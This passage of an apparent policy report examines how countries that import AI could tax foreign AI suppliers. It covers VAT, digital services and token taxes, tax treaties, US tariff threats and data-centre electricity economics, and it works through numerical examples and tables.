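Some suppliers have no local subsidiary to tax. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) notes that British customers of a company such as OpenAI sign contracts with its Irish or American entity. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) points out that a group can also move its software and patents to an affiliate in a low-tax country. The affiliate then charges the rest of the group for using them.

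*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a catalogue of proposals from Vanderbilt University, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no US federal corporate income tax because they are not yet profitable. Large profitable companies often pay well below the US rate of 21%. Ramzanali cites effective rates of 7.9% for Alphabet and 2.4% for Microsoft.

### Taxes on sales

Value added tax (VAT) is a tax on household spending that businesses collect. If a family in a country with 20% VAT buys an AI subscription for €20 before tax, the seller charges €24 and sends €4 to that country's government. A business that buys the same subscription can subtract the €4 from the VAT it owes on its own sales, so only the final customer bears the tax. Sellers work out where customers live from billing addresses, bank cards and internet connections. Some customers give a false address or pretend to be a business,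 but a large AI company can't easily hide millions of subscriptions.

Most countries outside the United States already have a VAT, so extending it to foreign AI is fairly easy. But a VAT misses services that people get free in return for seeing adverts or handing over data. It also applies to both domestic and foreign products, whether or not the seller makes a profit.

A digital services tax applies to the revenue that a large digital company earns from users in a country. The company pays it and cannot deduct licence fees. Britain has charged 2% since 2020. On the £100 million of sales in the example, that rate would bring in £2 million, four times as much as corporate tax. The British tax covers search engines, social media and online marketplaces, so the government would have to extend it to AI services in general.

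Revenue is harder to move abroad than profit, but companies can still attribute AI revenue to other products. If an office software package costs €30 a month and includes an AI assistant, the seller can claim that the assistant accounts for only €3 of the price. A revenue tax also applies regardless of costs, so even a company that makes a loss has to pay. Rates therefore tend to be low. Wossnig reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested a levy of about 3% on revenue from the use of AI models.

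Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* proposes charging digital services taxes through the VAT system, and only on what households buy, because taxing what businesses use can make production wasteful. Suppose AI can handle an insurance claim for €9 and staff can do it for €10. If a tax raises the price of the AI to €11, the insurer will keep using staff, even though this costs the economy more.

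### Withholding taxes on licence fees

A withholding tax applies to the licence fee itself as it leaves the country. If a bank in Warsaw owes an American AI company €100 and the rate is 30%, the bank sends €70 to the company and €30 to the Polish treasury. The tax office can check the payment against the bank's accounts, and the bank has a reason to declare the fee because it wants to deduct it from its own profit. Collecting the tax from households is much harder, since a family paying €20 by card will not fill in a tax form. A government could ask card companies to collect the tax instead.

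The foreign company legally owes the tax, but contracts often make the customer cover it. To leave the company with €100 after a 30% tax, the customer would have to pay €142.86. Companies can also route payments through a country whose tax treaty sets a lower rate, or relabel a licence fee as payment for a service that the tax does not cover.

### Taxes on robots and data centres

A robot tax is a charge on the robots a factory or warehouse uses, or on the income they produce, and the business using them pays it. Officials can count robots because they are hard to hide and have to be where the work is, but defining them is harder. An arm that welds cars clearly counts, but a self-driving tractor or an automatic checkout might not. South Korea's 2017 policy, often called the first robot tax, only reduced a tax break for companies that invested in automation.

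A tax on robots does not reach the profit of the foreign company that owns the AI model running them. It may also discourage local factories from buying machines that would make the country richer. For this reason, Korinek and Lockwood consider taxes on robots and compute a second choice, at least while people still do most of the consuming.

Data centres are another visible target. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) discusses taxing their electricity, water or reserved power capacity. The operator would normally pay, and utilities already meter electricity and water. A tax on electricity would encourage operators to use less of it, while a tax on reserved capacity would encourage them to draw power more steadily. But tax officials would struggle to separate AI from other computing in the same building, and companies could move the work to a country with lower taxes.

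Taxes on data centres and their electricity are a poor way to reach a foreign AI company's profit because the data centres and the customers are often in different countries. If Portuguese firms use models that run in Finland, Portugal collects nothing from a tax on data centres, and Finland taxes a service that its own people may not use. These taxes might also raise little money. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, point out that electricity is easier to measure than robots, but they also cite an estimate that natural resources earn less than 5% of all income.

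### Who really pays

A company that pays a tax may recover the money by raising its prices. The table adds taxes to the earlier example, in which a country buys 100 − p units of an AI service at price p and each unit costs the supplier 10 to provide. The national total is buyers' surplus plus tax revenue.

| Market and tax | Price | Buyers' surplus | Tax collected | National total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
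| Foreign monopoly, no tax | 55 | 1,012.5 | 0 | 1,012.5 |
| Foreign monopoly, tax of 10 per unit | 60 | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |
| Foreign monopoly, 10% tax on revenue | 55.6 | 988 | 247 | 1,235 |
| Foreign monopoly, 30% tax on profit | 55 | 1,012.5 | 607.5 | 1,620 |
| Competition, no tax | 10 | 4,050 | 0 | 4,050 |
| Competition, tax of 10 per unit | 20 | 3,200 | 800 | 4,000 |

With a tax of 10 per unit, the monopolist raises its price by only 5, because a bigger increase would drive away too many customers. Buyers lose 212.5 and the treasury gains 400, so the country is better off by 187.5. If suppliers compete instead, they already sell at cost and have to pass on the whole tax. Buyers lose 850 and the treasury gains 800, so the country is worse off by 50.

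The economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer showed in the early 1980s that a country can gain by taxing imports from a foreign monopolist, because part of the tax comes out of the monopolist's profit. For a small tax, the gain is roughly:

gain per unit sold ≈ tax per unit × (1 − pass-through)

Pass-through is one half in the monopoly example, but with some other patterns of demand, a monopolist raises its price by more than the tax, and the country loses. Even when a unit tax helps, it can be too high. The best tax in the example is 30, which brings the national total to 1,350. If the tax rises further, the country loses more from people giving up the service than it gains from the supplier.

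A tax on profit does not change the price, because the price that maximizes the supplier's profit before a 30% tax also maximizes it after the tax. In theory it is the best of these taxes, but it is the hardest to collect. One method is to tax a share of the company's worldwide profit equal to the country's share of its sales. If a company made $10 billion worldwide and 2% of its sales were in Portugal, Portugal would tax $200 million of the profit. A revenue tax is easier to collect, and it does nearly as well in this example because the service costs little to provide. At 25%, it would collect about 614 and bring the national total to about 1,550.

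All these gains depend on the supplier staying. If it left to avoid the 30% profit tax, buyers would lose their whole surplus of 1,012.5, so the tax is worth the risk only if the chance of the supplier leaving is below 37.5%. A supplier that still makes 1,417.5 after tax has good reason to stay, but it might leave one small country to discourage larger ones from copying the tax.

Korinek and Lockwood argue that governments can tax true rents heavily without harming production, but some of the supplier's profit has to pay for training. One small country's tax will hardly affect whether a company trains its next model, but the same tax charged by most of the world might affect it.

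A tax can work better when firms run open-weight models locally. In the earlier case, a slightly worse rival stops the better supplier from charging more than 25. If the government taxes both at 10 per unit, the rival's price rises to 20 and the better supplier can charge 35. Buyers then pay the entire tax, and the national total falls from 2,812.5 to 2,762.5. But if the rival is an untaxed open-weight model that firms run on their own machines, the better supplier has to keep its price at 25. It pays the whole tax out of its profit, and the national total rises to 3,562.5.

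### The argument over token taxes

A token tax is a charge on each unit of AI use. Wossnig reports that the American businessman Mark Cuban has proposed a federal charge per token, and that Mallory McMorrow, a Senate candidate in Michigan, wants a token tax to pay for a fund for workers. Both proposals are for the United States, where most providers are based, but Irwin and colleagues argue that token taxes would also suit countries without AI companies. A government could collect the tax where people use a model, even if the model runs abroad.

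The writer Dave Friedman, whose objections Wossnig summarises, replies that a token is only an accounting unit. AI companies write the software that divides text into tokens, so they can change the number of tokens without changing the service. With a fixed charge per token, Anthropic's change to how Claude Sonnet 5 divides text would have raised the tax on English text by 42%. A company could also lower its tax by dividing text into larger pieces.

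Friedman also objects that prices change too fast for a fixed charge, and says that the price per token has fallen roughly 200-fold a year. At most, that is true of models of a given ability, not of the best ones. But a fixed charge would be a problem even if prices stayed the same, because they vary so widely between models. A charge of $1 per million output tokens would triple the price of the cheapest American models, from $0.50 to $1.50, but add only 2.5% to the $40 price of the best. A school using a cheap model as a tutor would pay far more tax, relative to its bill, than a bank using the best one.

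Irwin and colleagues avoid most of this by making the tax a percentage of the bill. If a customer owes $1 for tokens and the rate is 10%, the AI company pays the government 10 cents. The tax then rises and falls with prices, and changing the number of tokens affects it only if the bill changes too. But this is a tax on revenue, with the strengths and weaknesses of a digital services tax. It also undermines one of their arguments for taxing tokens rather than computation, which is that a token tax would stay the same if a company halved the computation behind each answer. A percentage tax would fall if the company passed the saving on to customers.

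Irwin and colleagues propose three kinds of checks on AI companies. The cloud company that runs the model would compare the number of tokens the AI company reports with its own records. If that failed, the government would charge a standard amount based on average use of that type of model, with different rates for different languages. As a last resort, auditors would inspect how the model produces its answers, including any hidden reasoning. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that only the audits would work today, and AI companies would resist them to protect their secrets. For a percentage tax, a simpler check might be enough, since officials could compare the company's declared sales with what customers paid.

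A tax on token sales would miss firms that run open-weight models on their own computers, because they buy no tokens. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips, perhaps with monitoring built into the hardware. This would require a lot of surveillance to enforce a tax that buyers might end up paying. Leaving self-hosted models untaxed would lose revenue, but it would also limit how much of the tax other suppliers could pass on to buyers.

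Irwin and colleagues follow Korinek and Lockwood in exempting business use from the token tax. This avoids distorting how firms work, but businesses use much of the AI that replaces workers. An insurer could replace its claims department with AI and pay no token tax, so the tax would be a weak substitute for taxes on wages.

Friedman's remaining objection is that taxing domestic providers would send customers to foreign ones. This is a serious problem for the United States, but it matters much less for a country that imports AI and taxes every supplier selling to its people.

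Growiec and colleagues doubt that a token tax would raise much in the long run. In their model, production needs both thinking, which people or AI can do, and physical capital such as computers and robots. As AI becomes abundant, physical capital becomes the scarce input, and its owners earn a growing share of income. AI services earn a shrinking share, so a tax on them raises less and less relative to the economy. This assumes that each input earns roughly what it contributes, but a company with a lasting monopoly could keep charging more.

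### Wossnig's simulation of Britain

Wossnig simulates Britain's economy and assumes that a foreign company owns the AI model and keeps its monopoly. The simulation divides the economy into routine work, done by people and robots, and cognitive work, done by people and AI. The company charges a markup equal to a quarter of the value that cognitive work produces. Once automation is nearly complete, the markup comes to about 13% of national output, and it leaves Britain every year as a tax-deductible licence fee.

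| Policy | Revenue, % of output | Foreign share of Britain's capital |
|---|---|---|
| No new taxes | 0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on robot income | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% digital services tax on AI | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% withholding tax, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |
| Robot tax and digital services tax together | 5.2 | 48% |

The revenue column includes corporate tax, which collects almost nothing because competition removes the ordinary profit and the licence fee takes the rest. Moving most of the computing abroad doesn't change revenue or ownership in the long run. The digital services tax collects nearly as much as the withholding tax at a third of the rate because it applies to everything AI produces, about 37% of output, while the withholding tax applies only to the licence fee. The digital services tax rate is five times that of Britain's existing tax.

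Wossnig assumes the size of the rent, based on research into markups at American companies in general, since no mature AI market exists to study. Varying the markup from 10% to 40% changes the amounts but not which taxes work best. But that ranking follows largely from how the economic model works. Corporate tax misses the rent because Wossnig assumes that all of it leaves the country as a deductible fee.

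The ownership figures depend just as heavily on what the foreign company does with its money. In the main version there is no trade in goods, so the company can spend its British income only on British assets, and it gradually buys most of the country's capital. If it took all the rent home as goods instead, it would eventually own none of that capital, but Britain would have less to invest and its output would be about a quarter lower. Wossnig considers an even split between buying assets and taking goods home more realistic. That would put foreign ownership between zero and 69%.

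In another version, the AI company supplies less when taxes reduce its income. British output falls to about 78% of its untaxed level, and revenue is 5% to 25% lower than if the company had not reacted. The size of the fall in output is illustrative, but a tax can reduce output by more than it raises in revenue. The company can also report its British income in a low-tax country. If it can do this easily when several taxes are in force, Britain's revenue falls from 7.6% of output to 5.3%, and the foreign share of Britain's capital rises from 34% to 48%. Rules on where companies report their income would therefore matter more than the location of their servers.

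Competition from open-weight models can also remove the rent. If these models become good enough, foreign ownership falls towards zero in the simulation without any new tax, but the government has no rent left to collect. The demand example suggests that this is still the better outcome for the country as a whole, which gets 4,050 under competition and would get only 3,037.5 even if a tax took all of the monopolist's profit.

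### Replacing lost taxes on wages

Some of the money from new AI taxes would only replace what governments lose when AI takes over paid work. Wossnig notes that taxes take about a third of what it costs to employ a worker in the OECD. Suppose a firm replaces a clerk who costs it €45,000 a year, including €15,000 in tax, with an AI service costing €9,000. A 10% tax on the AI company's revenue brings in €900. If the firm keeps the €36,000 it saves as profit, corporate tax at 25% brings in another €9,000, and the government is still €5,100 short. If competition forces the firm to pass the saving on to customers, the government is €14,100 short.

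To recover the €15,000 from the AI service alone, the government would have to tax it at 167%. As AI gets cheaper, a tax on buying it can replace less of the revenue from taxing wages. But the government loses nothing if the clerk soon finds another job at the same pay.

Ieong, Saputra and colleagues simulated these effects for an average OECD country in six scenarios in *When AI Grows the Economy but Shrinks the Tax Base*. Total tax revenue over ten years ranged from roughly unchanged to 15% lower. With the cost of supporting displaced workers included, the government was up to 28% worse off. The results only illustrate what could happen, and countries that rely less on taxing wages would probably lose less. The United States relies heavily on taxing labour, which provides about three quarters of its federal tax revenue, according to Ramzanali.

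If a country collects a third of its output in tax, close to the OECD average, a 15% fall in revenue would cost it 5% of output. Wossnig's robot tax and digital services tax together raise 5.2% of output. In the worst scenario, almost all of that would replace lost revenue, and the government would still be short by about 4% of output after supporting displaced workers. In the mildest scenario, almost all of it would be additional revenue. The two simulations describe different economies, so this comparison gives only a rough sense of scale.

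The loss could be much larger if people did hardly any of the work. Korinek and Lockwood calculate the most that a government could collect from taxes on labour:

maximum revenue ÷ output = (1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here 1 − α is labour's share of output, and ε measures how much less people work when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the most a government could collect is 46% of output when labour earns 60% of it, 18% when labour earns 20%, and about 5% when labour earns 5%. Maximum revenue could still rise if output grew fast enough. If output tripled while the maximum share fell from 46% to 18%, maximum revenue would rise by about 18%.

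In an interview with Reed (2026), Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, recommended paying for the transition with corporate income tax and argued against token taxes and public stakes in companies. One reason to agree is that, as in the example of the clerk, corporate tax can take a share of what a local firm saves by using foreign AI, and that saving may be far larger than the AI company's own profit. Corporate tax also uses a system that already exists. But it raises little from the AI company itself or from savings that firms pass on to their customers.

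Korinek and Lockwood would mainly tax consumption, along with rents where governments can identify them. A steady tax on consumption works like a tax on wages combined with a one-off tax on existing wealth, so it still raises money when wages shrink, and it does not discourage investment. The rate might have to be high, since they calculate that the United States would need a rate of about 37.5% to replace all its current taxes this way.

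The tax on rents matters more for an AI importer than in their analysis, which leaves out foreign owners. The owners of an AI company pay a consumption tax when they spend their money. If they live in California, they will spend most of it there, and the country whose people paid for the AI will collect hardly any tax from them.

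## What stops a country from collecting these taxes?

Taxing a foreign AI company's profit costs buyers least, but tax treaties stop many governments from doing so. Those treaties mostly don't cover taxes on revenue, but the United States has responded to such taxes by threatening tariffs.

### What tax treaties allow

Under most tax treaties, a country can tax a foreign company's business profits only if the company has a permanent establishment there. A permanent establishment is a fixed place of business, such as an office or factory, or an agent who regularly makes contracts for the company. A website doesn't count, though a server that the company controls can. An American AI company that sells £100 million of subscriptions to British customers from California therefore owes Britain no tax on its profit. If it opens a London office, Britain can tax only the profit from that office's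 work.

Treaties also cap withholding taxes. Britain's treaty with the United States sets the rate on licence fees at zero, so the 30% tax in Wossnig's simulation would need a new treaty. Poland's 1974 treaty allows 10%, so the Warsaw bank in the earlier example would hold back €10 of its €100 fee instead of €30. It might hold back nothing, because OECD guidance treats an ordinary payment for the use of software as business profit, which a country can tax only if the seller has a fixed presence there.

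Some poorer countries, including Kenya, have more freedom to collect these taxes because they have no tax treaty with the United States. Since the end of 2024, Kenya has treated 10% of a foreign digital company's local sales as profit and taxed that at 30%, which comes to 3% of sales. But a company can sometimes avoid such a tax by selling through an affiliate in a country that has a tax treaty with the customer's country.

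Treaties generally cover taxes on income, which is partly why governments based digital services taxes on revenue.

### The global minimum tax

In 2021 more than 130 countries backed a two-part OECD deal on taxing multinationals. The first part would have taken a quarter of a very large company's profit above 10% of revenue and divided it among the countries where its customers were, for them to tax. Suppose an AI company had revenue of $100 billion and profit of $40 billion. Countries would have divided $7.5 billion of that profit, and one with 2% of the company's sales could have taxed $150 million. At a rate of 25%, this would have raised $37.5 million, nearly the same as a 2% digital services tax on the company's $2 billion of local sales. The plan could not take effect without the United States, which rejected the whole deal in January 2025.

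The second part is a minimum tax of 15% on the profits of groups with revenue above €750 million, and many countries now charge it. Suppose an American group reports £90 million of British licence fees in a country that taxes them at 5%. Raising the tax to the 15% minimum would bring in another £9 million. That country has the first right to collect it, then the parent company's country, and finally other countries where the group operates. In January 2026 the countries in the deal exempted American groups from the second and third steps. Britain therefore can't collect any of the £9 million, even if the low-tax country chooses not to. Britain might not have received much under the original rules either, because they divided the money according to where a group had staff and physical assets, regardless of where its customers were.

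American pressure produced the exemption. In 2025 Congress drafted an extra tax on investors from countries whose taxes it considered unfair, then dropped it after the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American groups.

### The UN tax convention

Many developing countries want the United Nations to write new tax rules. *The UN Global Tax Treaty, Explained* (Bajpai, 2026) describes a framework convention with two protocols, one on tax disputes and one on taxing cross-border services, including digital ones. Negotiators have three years and nine sessions to finish. They had published formal drafts of all three agreements by September, about a year before the deadline, according to *UN Tax Convention negotiations* (2026) by Eurodad, a European network that campaigns on debt and development. Fabricius (2026) wrote the same month, in *Africa Fights for a Fair Share of Global Tax*, that the negotiators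 had not yet settled their fundamental differences.

For AI importers, the most important question may be whether existing treaties must be renegotiated to fit the UN tax convention. Law360's *Nations Defend UN Tax Pact Requiring Treaty Renegotiations* reports that some governments supported such a duty in August. Without it, existing treaties could stop a country from using a right to tax digital services that it gained under the convention. The United States walked out of the talks in February 2025, and the convention can't change US treaties unless the United States joins. If Ireland joined, the convention could still help countries tax sales that American companies make through Ireland.

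### Customs duties on digital imports

In 1998 the members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) agreed to a moratorium on customs duties on electronic transmissions, such as downloaded software, and then renewed it a couple of years at a time. The last renewal ran out in March 2026, around the end of a ministerial conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon. Trade β Blog's *The WTO conference was worse than we expected* (2026) criticises governments there for pledging support for the trading system while doing little to help it. In October the WTO's General Council also failed to reach a decision, and Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions* describes the moratorium as "currently lapsed".

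Sixty-seven WTO members have their own agreement on electronic commerce, which bans such duties among them. Trade β Blog's *US, Brazil join India, Pakistan in querying WTO status of e-commerce deal* (2026) reports that the United States, Brazil, India and Pakistan questioned its legal status in July, while Singapore and China defended the agreement.

Countries outside that group may therefore be free to charge a duty on foreign AI, unless another trade agreement forbids it. The lapse has a limited effect because the moratorium never covered VAT or digital services taxes. A customs duty would also be a poor choice because officials would have to value millions of answers arriving as data. The United States could easily call the duty discriminatory, since it would apply only to imports. The United States has also begun to limit other digital taxes through its trade deals. In October 2025, Malaysia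 and Cambodia signed agreements promising not to charge digital services taxes that discriminate against American companies.

### What digital services taxes have raised

Britain's tax has been simple to collect. It applies only to groups with more than £500 million of worldwide revenue and £25 million of British revenue from the services it covers (UK government, *Digital services tax review report*). The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the Digital Services Tax* found that the tax raised 30% more than forecast in its first year, and that tax officials had yet to find any company breaking the rules. Receipts reached £944 million in 2025–26, up 17% on the year before (Bloomberg Law, *Tech Companies Pay £944 Million in UK Digital Services Taxes*, 2026). Official forecasters expect £1.4 billion in 2030–31, although the Treasury still calls the tax temporary (Bloomberg Tax, *Digital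 Services Tax Revenue in UK to Hit £1.4 Billion by 2031*, 2025).

France has charged a 3% digital tax since 2019 and collected roughly €750 million from it in 2024. Italy and Austria also have digital taxes. These taxes raise useful but small sums. Britain's receipts, for example, are about 0.03% of its national output.

It is less clear who paid. Amazon raised the fees it charges British sellers by 2% and French sellers by 3%, matching the tax rates. Google added 2% to the price of adverts shown in Britain, including those bought by foreign advertisers. The UK government's review also found that some groups passed part of the cost on to customers. But Google sells adverts by auction, so advertisers can bid a little less to offset the surcharge. Google therefore probably passes on less of the tax than its listed prices imply.

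### Why Canada and India gave up their taxes

Canada's 3% tax covered sales going back to 2022, and the first payments were due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June, President Trump broke off trade talks over the tax. Canada, which sends about three quarters of its goods exports to the United States, cancelled the tax on 29 June, and the talks resumed. But on 1 August the United States raised its tariff on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35%, and in October Trump broke off talks again, this time over a television advert.

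India has ended both of its digital taxes. It dropped a 2% levy on foreign online sellers in August 2024, after complaints that the levy was vague and hard to comply with. It dropped a 6% levy on online adverts in April 2025, during trade negotiations with Washington. By the end of August 2025, many Indian goods faced a 50% American tariff, half of it a penalty for buying Russian oil.

Nobody knows what would have happened if the two countries had kept their taxes. But giving up the taxes did not get either country lasting protection from tariffs.

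### American threats in 2026

*The UK tax that makes President Trump furious* (Lacey, 2026), a post for the campaign group Tax Justice UK, reports that Trump threatened Britain with a "big tariff" in April over its digital services tax. On 26 June, he threatened any country that introduced such a tax on American companies with an immediate 100% tariff on all the goods it sold to the United States, whatever its trade deal said (South China Morning Post's *Trump threatens 100% tariff on countries that impose digital services tax* (2026)). He singled out European countries that were close to introducing one.

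Trump threatened 100% tariffs over digital services taxes a day after the European Union ratified its trade deal with the United States (Stan 2026, *Trump threatens 100% tariffs over digital services taxes*). The European Commission replied that member states had a right to levy these taxes, which in its view do not discriminate against foreign companies (Interia Biznes' *UE zareagowała na groźby USA*).

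Trump may have trouble carrying out the threat as worded. Xinhua's *Trump vows 100-pct tariff on countries imposing digital services tax* (2026) reports that in February the Supreme Court struck down the tariffs he had imposed under an emergency powers law. He replaced them with a 10% tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act, which allows tariffs of up to 15% for up to 150 days. Section 301 of the same act sets no maximum rate but requires an investigation beforehand, which usually takes months.

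The administration has been using Section 301 for other disputes. In July Trump announced an investigation of the EU over its fines on American technology companies (CBS News, *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices*). In November the US trade representative's office ruled against 14 economies over excess manufacturing capacity (USTR 2026).

A threat can work even if nobody carries it out. Poland's government had planned a 3% digital tax, which it expected to raise up to 3 billion złoty a year, or roughly $800 million (Interia Biznes, *Podatek cyfrowy w Polsce staje się faktem*). In late July the digital affairs minister was still promising to publish a draft by the end of the month (Rzeczpospolita, *Polska idzie śladem Francji i Wielkiej Brytanii*, 2026). By August the government was weighing the effect on relations with Washington, and Telepolis.pl's *Google i Facebook nadal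 będą drwić z Polski* suggested that the government might shelve the plan.

### What a 100% tariff would cost Britain

Britain sold about £59 billion of goods to the United States in 2024. Its digital services tax raises £944 million, or 1.6% of the value of those exports. If the tariff cost Britain more than that 1.6%, Britain would lose more than the tax raises.

Britain would not lose the full value of each lost sale, because some goods would find other buyers and some workers would find other jobs. A rough formula for the annual cost is:

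cost = X × (f × h + (1 − f) × c)

X is the value of exports before the tariff, f is the share of sales lost, h is the lasting loss on each pound of lost sales, and c is the price cut that exporters make to keep the rest.

| Sales lost (f) | Loss per £1 of lost sales (h) | Price cut on the rest (c) | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 5p | none | £0.7 billion |
| 50% | 10p | 5% | £4.4 billion |
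| 75% | 20p | 10% | £10.3 billion |

These inputs are guesses, but the first row probably understates the harm. A 100% tariff would double the price of British goods at the American border unless exporters cut their prices, while German and Japanese rivals would not pay it. If exporters lost half of these sales and did not cut prices, Britain would lose more than the tax brings in even if each pound of lost sales cost it only 3.2p.

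The comparison also overstates Britain's gain from the tax, because British businesses pay part of it through higher prices. If they pay half, Britain gains only £472 million from foreign companies. In the middle case, keeping the tax would then be worthwhile only if the chance of the tariff were below about 11%. But if Britain gave way three months after the tariff began, and the tariff then ended, the cost would be about £1.1 billion, and keeping the tax would be worthwhile if the chance of the tariff were below about 43%.

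The tax would be worth keeping if the retaliation were smaller. In 2021 the United States drew up a 25% tariff on about $890 million of British goods over the same tax, but never imposed it. Even if Britain had lost all those sales, at a loss of 10 cents per dollar of sales the cost would have been under $90 million, far less than the tax was raising.

Much higher AI revenue would also change this calculation. Suppose Britain charged 10% on AI sales and half of that came out of foreign companies' profits. Britain's gain from the tax would match its loss from the middle-case tariff once British customers spent about £89 billion a year on AI. In Wossnig's simulation of a nearly fully automated Britain, a 10% tax raises 3.7% of output. In an economy of today's size, that would be around £110 billion, almost twice the value of all the goods Britain sells to America. A tariff on goods alone would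 then be too weak to deter Britain. But the United States would also have much more to lose from the tax, and might threaten to cut off Britain's access to the AI.

### Suppliers that leave and neighbours that undercut

A company can also withdraw its service. In 2023 Canada passed a law requiring large platforms to pay news publishers for linking to their articles. Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram in Canada, while Google agreed to pay C$100 million a year for an exemption. News earned Meta very little, so it lost little by blocking it. An AI company would lose far more by leaving a whole country, but it might withhold one expensive feature or launch its new models there last.

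Neighbours can't easily undercut a tax based on where customers live, because people don't move abroad to pay less tax on a chatbot. Countries compete harder over where companies put their offices and report their profits, and those that benefit have a reason to oppose shared taxes. EU tax laws need every member's consent, and in 2019 Ireland, Sweden and Denmark blocked an EU-wide 3% digital services tax. Countries can also undercut one another by promising the United States not to tax its companies in return for lower tariffs than their neighbours face.

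### Would joint action help?

If several countries charge the same tax together, retaliating would hurt the United States more. The balance between their tax revenue and the exports they put at risk hardly changes, because both grow. Britain supplies about 2% of America's imported goods, while the EU supplies close to a fifth. A 100% tariff on everything from the EU would make many medicines and machines scarce or expensive for Americans. The EU also has a law, in force since 2023, that lets it answer economic pressure by restricting trade in services, where American companies have a lot to lose. An AI supplier would also find it much harder to abandon the whole European market than just Portugal.

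Agreeing on such a tax is the hard part, as the 2019 veto showed. When the European Commission proposed new sources of revenue for the EU budget in July 2025, it left out a digital levy. Countries that export more to the United States have more to lose, so a joint tax would probably last only if its members agreed to compensate any member the United States singled out.

### Taxing every supplier alike

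Britain's tax applies to any company above its thresholds, whatever its nationality, but most companies that large are American. A government could weaken the accusation of discrimination by lowering the thresholds so that its own AI companies would also pay. In France, for example, Mistral would pay the same rate as OpenAI.

The drawback is that taxing a weaker rival lets the stronger supplier charge more, as in the earlier example with two rivals. A government could avoid this by exempting open-weight models that firms run themselves, whoever made them. The US government might still object, since many of the best of these models are Chinese. Even neutral rules might not satisfy Trump, who has said that digital taxes in general are designed to harm American technology.

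VAT is harder to challenge because more than 170 countries already charge it on most of what people buy. Its effect on a country's living standards depends on how the supplier sets its prices. The table adds a 20% VAT to the earlier demand example, with all buyers as households.

| Market | Price with VAT | Buyers' surplus | VAT collected | National total | Total without VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
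| Foreign monopoly that adjusts its price | 56 | 968 | 411 | 1,379 | 1,012.5 |
| Foreign monopoly that adds VAT to its old price | 66 | 578 | 374 | 952 | 1,012.5 |
| Competition | 12 | 3,872 | 176 | 4,048 | 4,050 |

In the first row, the monopolist pays most of the tax out of its profit. But an AI company that charges the same pre-tax price worldwide would behave as in the second row, and the country would be slightly worse off. Under competition, VAT does almost no harm.

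VAT's main weakness is that most firms that replace staff with AI can reclaim the VAT they pay on it. VAT also carries some risk of US retaliation. In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to count other countries' VAT as an unfair practice when working out what tariffs to charge them. But most countries would have to refuse a demand to give up VAT, because it is one of their largest sources of revenue.

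## What can a country earn by supplying electricity and sites for data centres?

A country can also earn money by supplying foreign AI companies with the large amounts of electricity they need and with places to put their chips. Both are getting harder to find in the United States. These earnings are R in the rough sum for the country's net gain.

### Why AI companies build abroad

The world's data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, well above Britain's total consumption, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The report's central forecast for 2030 is 950 TWh, about 3% of the world's electricity. Kitson (2026), in *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030*, gives the agency's newest figure as about 1,000 TWh.

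Electricity grids grow much more slowly. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that a new power source in the United States took five years on average to connect to the grid in 2023, up from less than two years in the early 2000s. Large transformers take more than two years, and sometimes five, to arrive in North America. Some companies burn gas on site while they wait, but large gas turbines now take two to three years or more to arrive.

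Many Americans also don't want data centres near them. Inquisitr's *Trump threatens 'tremendous tax' on companies building data centers abroad* (2026) cites a survey in which 64% of registered voters opposed having one within ten miles of home and 13% supported it. *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (Daly and Cooper, 2026) reports that anger over data centres and electricity bills helped elect many Democrats in November who had promised to restrict the centres.

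Companies have other reasons to build abroad. Some countries require them to process certain data locally, and uses such as live translation and industrial robots may need nearby servers for quick responses.

But many other countries take longer than the United States to get a data centre running. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large one typically takes 22 months to start running in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. Each estimate outside the United States is based on only a few projects. IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that 140 proposed data centres in Britain could need 50 gigawatts, 5 more than the country's current peak demand. Countries with spare electricity are therefore in a strong position to attract data centres.

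### The sums for one gigawatt

A gigawatt is roughly the output of a typical nuclear power plant. A data centre that drew one gigawatt around the clock would use 8.76 million megawatt-hours a year. At $60 per megawatt-hour, it would pay $526 million a year for electricity.

Real sites use somewhat less electricity. Epoch AI assumes that a site with a gigawatt of computing equipment runs it at 71% of capacity on average, and that cooling and other equipment add 14% to its consumption. At $60 per megawatt-hour, the site's electricity bill would be about $425 million a year.

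The electricity bill is small compared with the cost of building the site. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that a one-gigawatt AI site costs about $41 billion to build, two thirds of it for computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a similar figure of $44 billion. At $526 million a year, the electricity bill would take 78 years to add up to $41 billion.

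Estimates of what the chips earn vary widely:

| How the owner uses one gigawatt | Revenue per year | $526 million as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Running OpenAI's business, late 2025 | about $10.5 billion | 5% |
| Renting out chips at ordinary rates | $12 billion | 4.4% |
| Renting out chips at spring 2026 list prices | about $24 billion | 2.2% |
| Renting out scarce capacity at short notice | up to $50 billion | 1% |
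| Selling the best models' output | over $100 billion | 0.5% |

The first row comes from SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026), which reports annualised revenue of just over $20 billion on about 1.9 gigawatts. OpenAI used some of that capacity for training and for free users. The third row scales up an estimate by Phillips-Robins and colleagues for a site a tenth of the size. The other rows come from *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The last row is a simulation that assumes customers would buy everything the site could produce.

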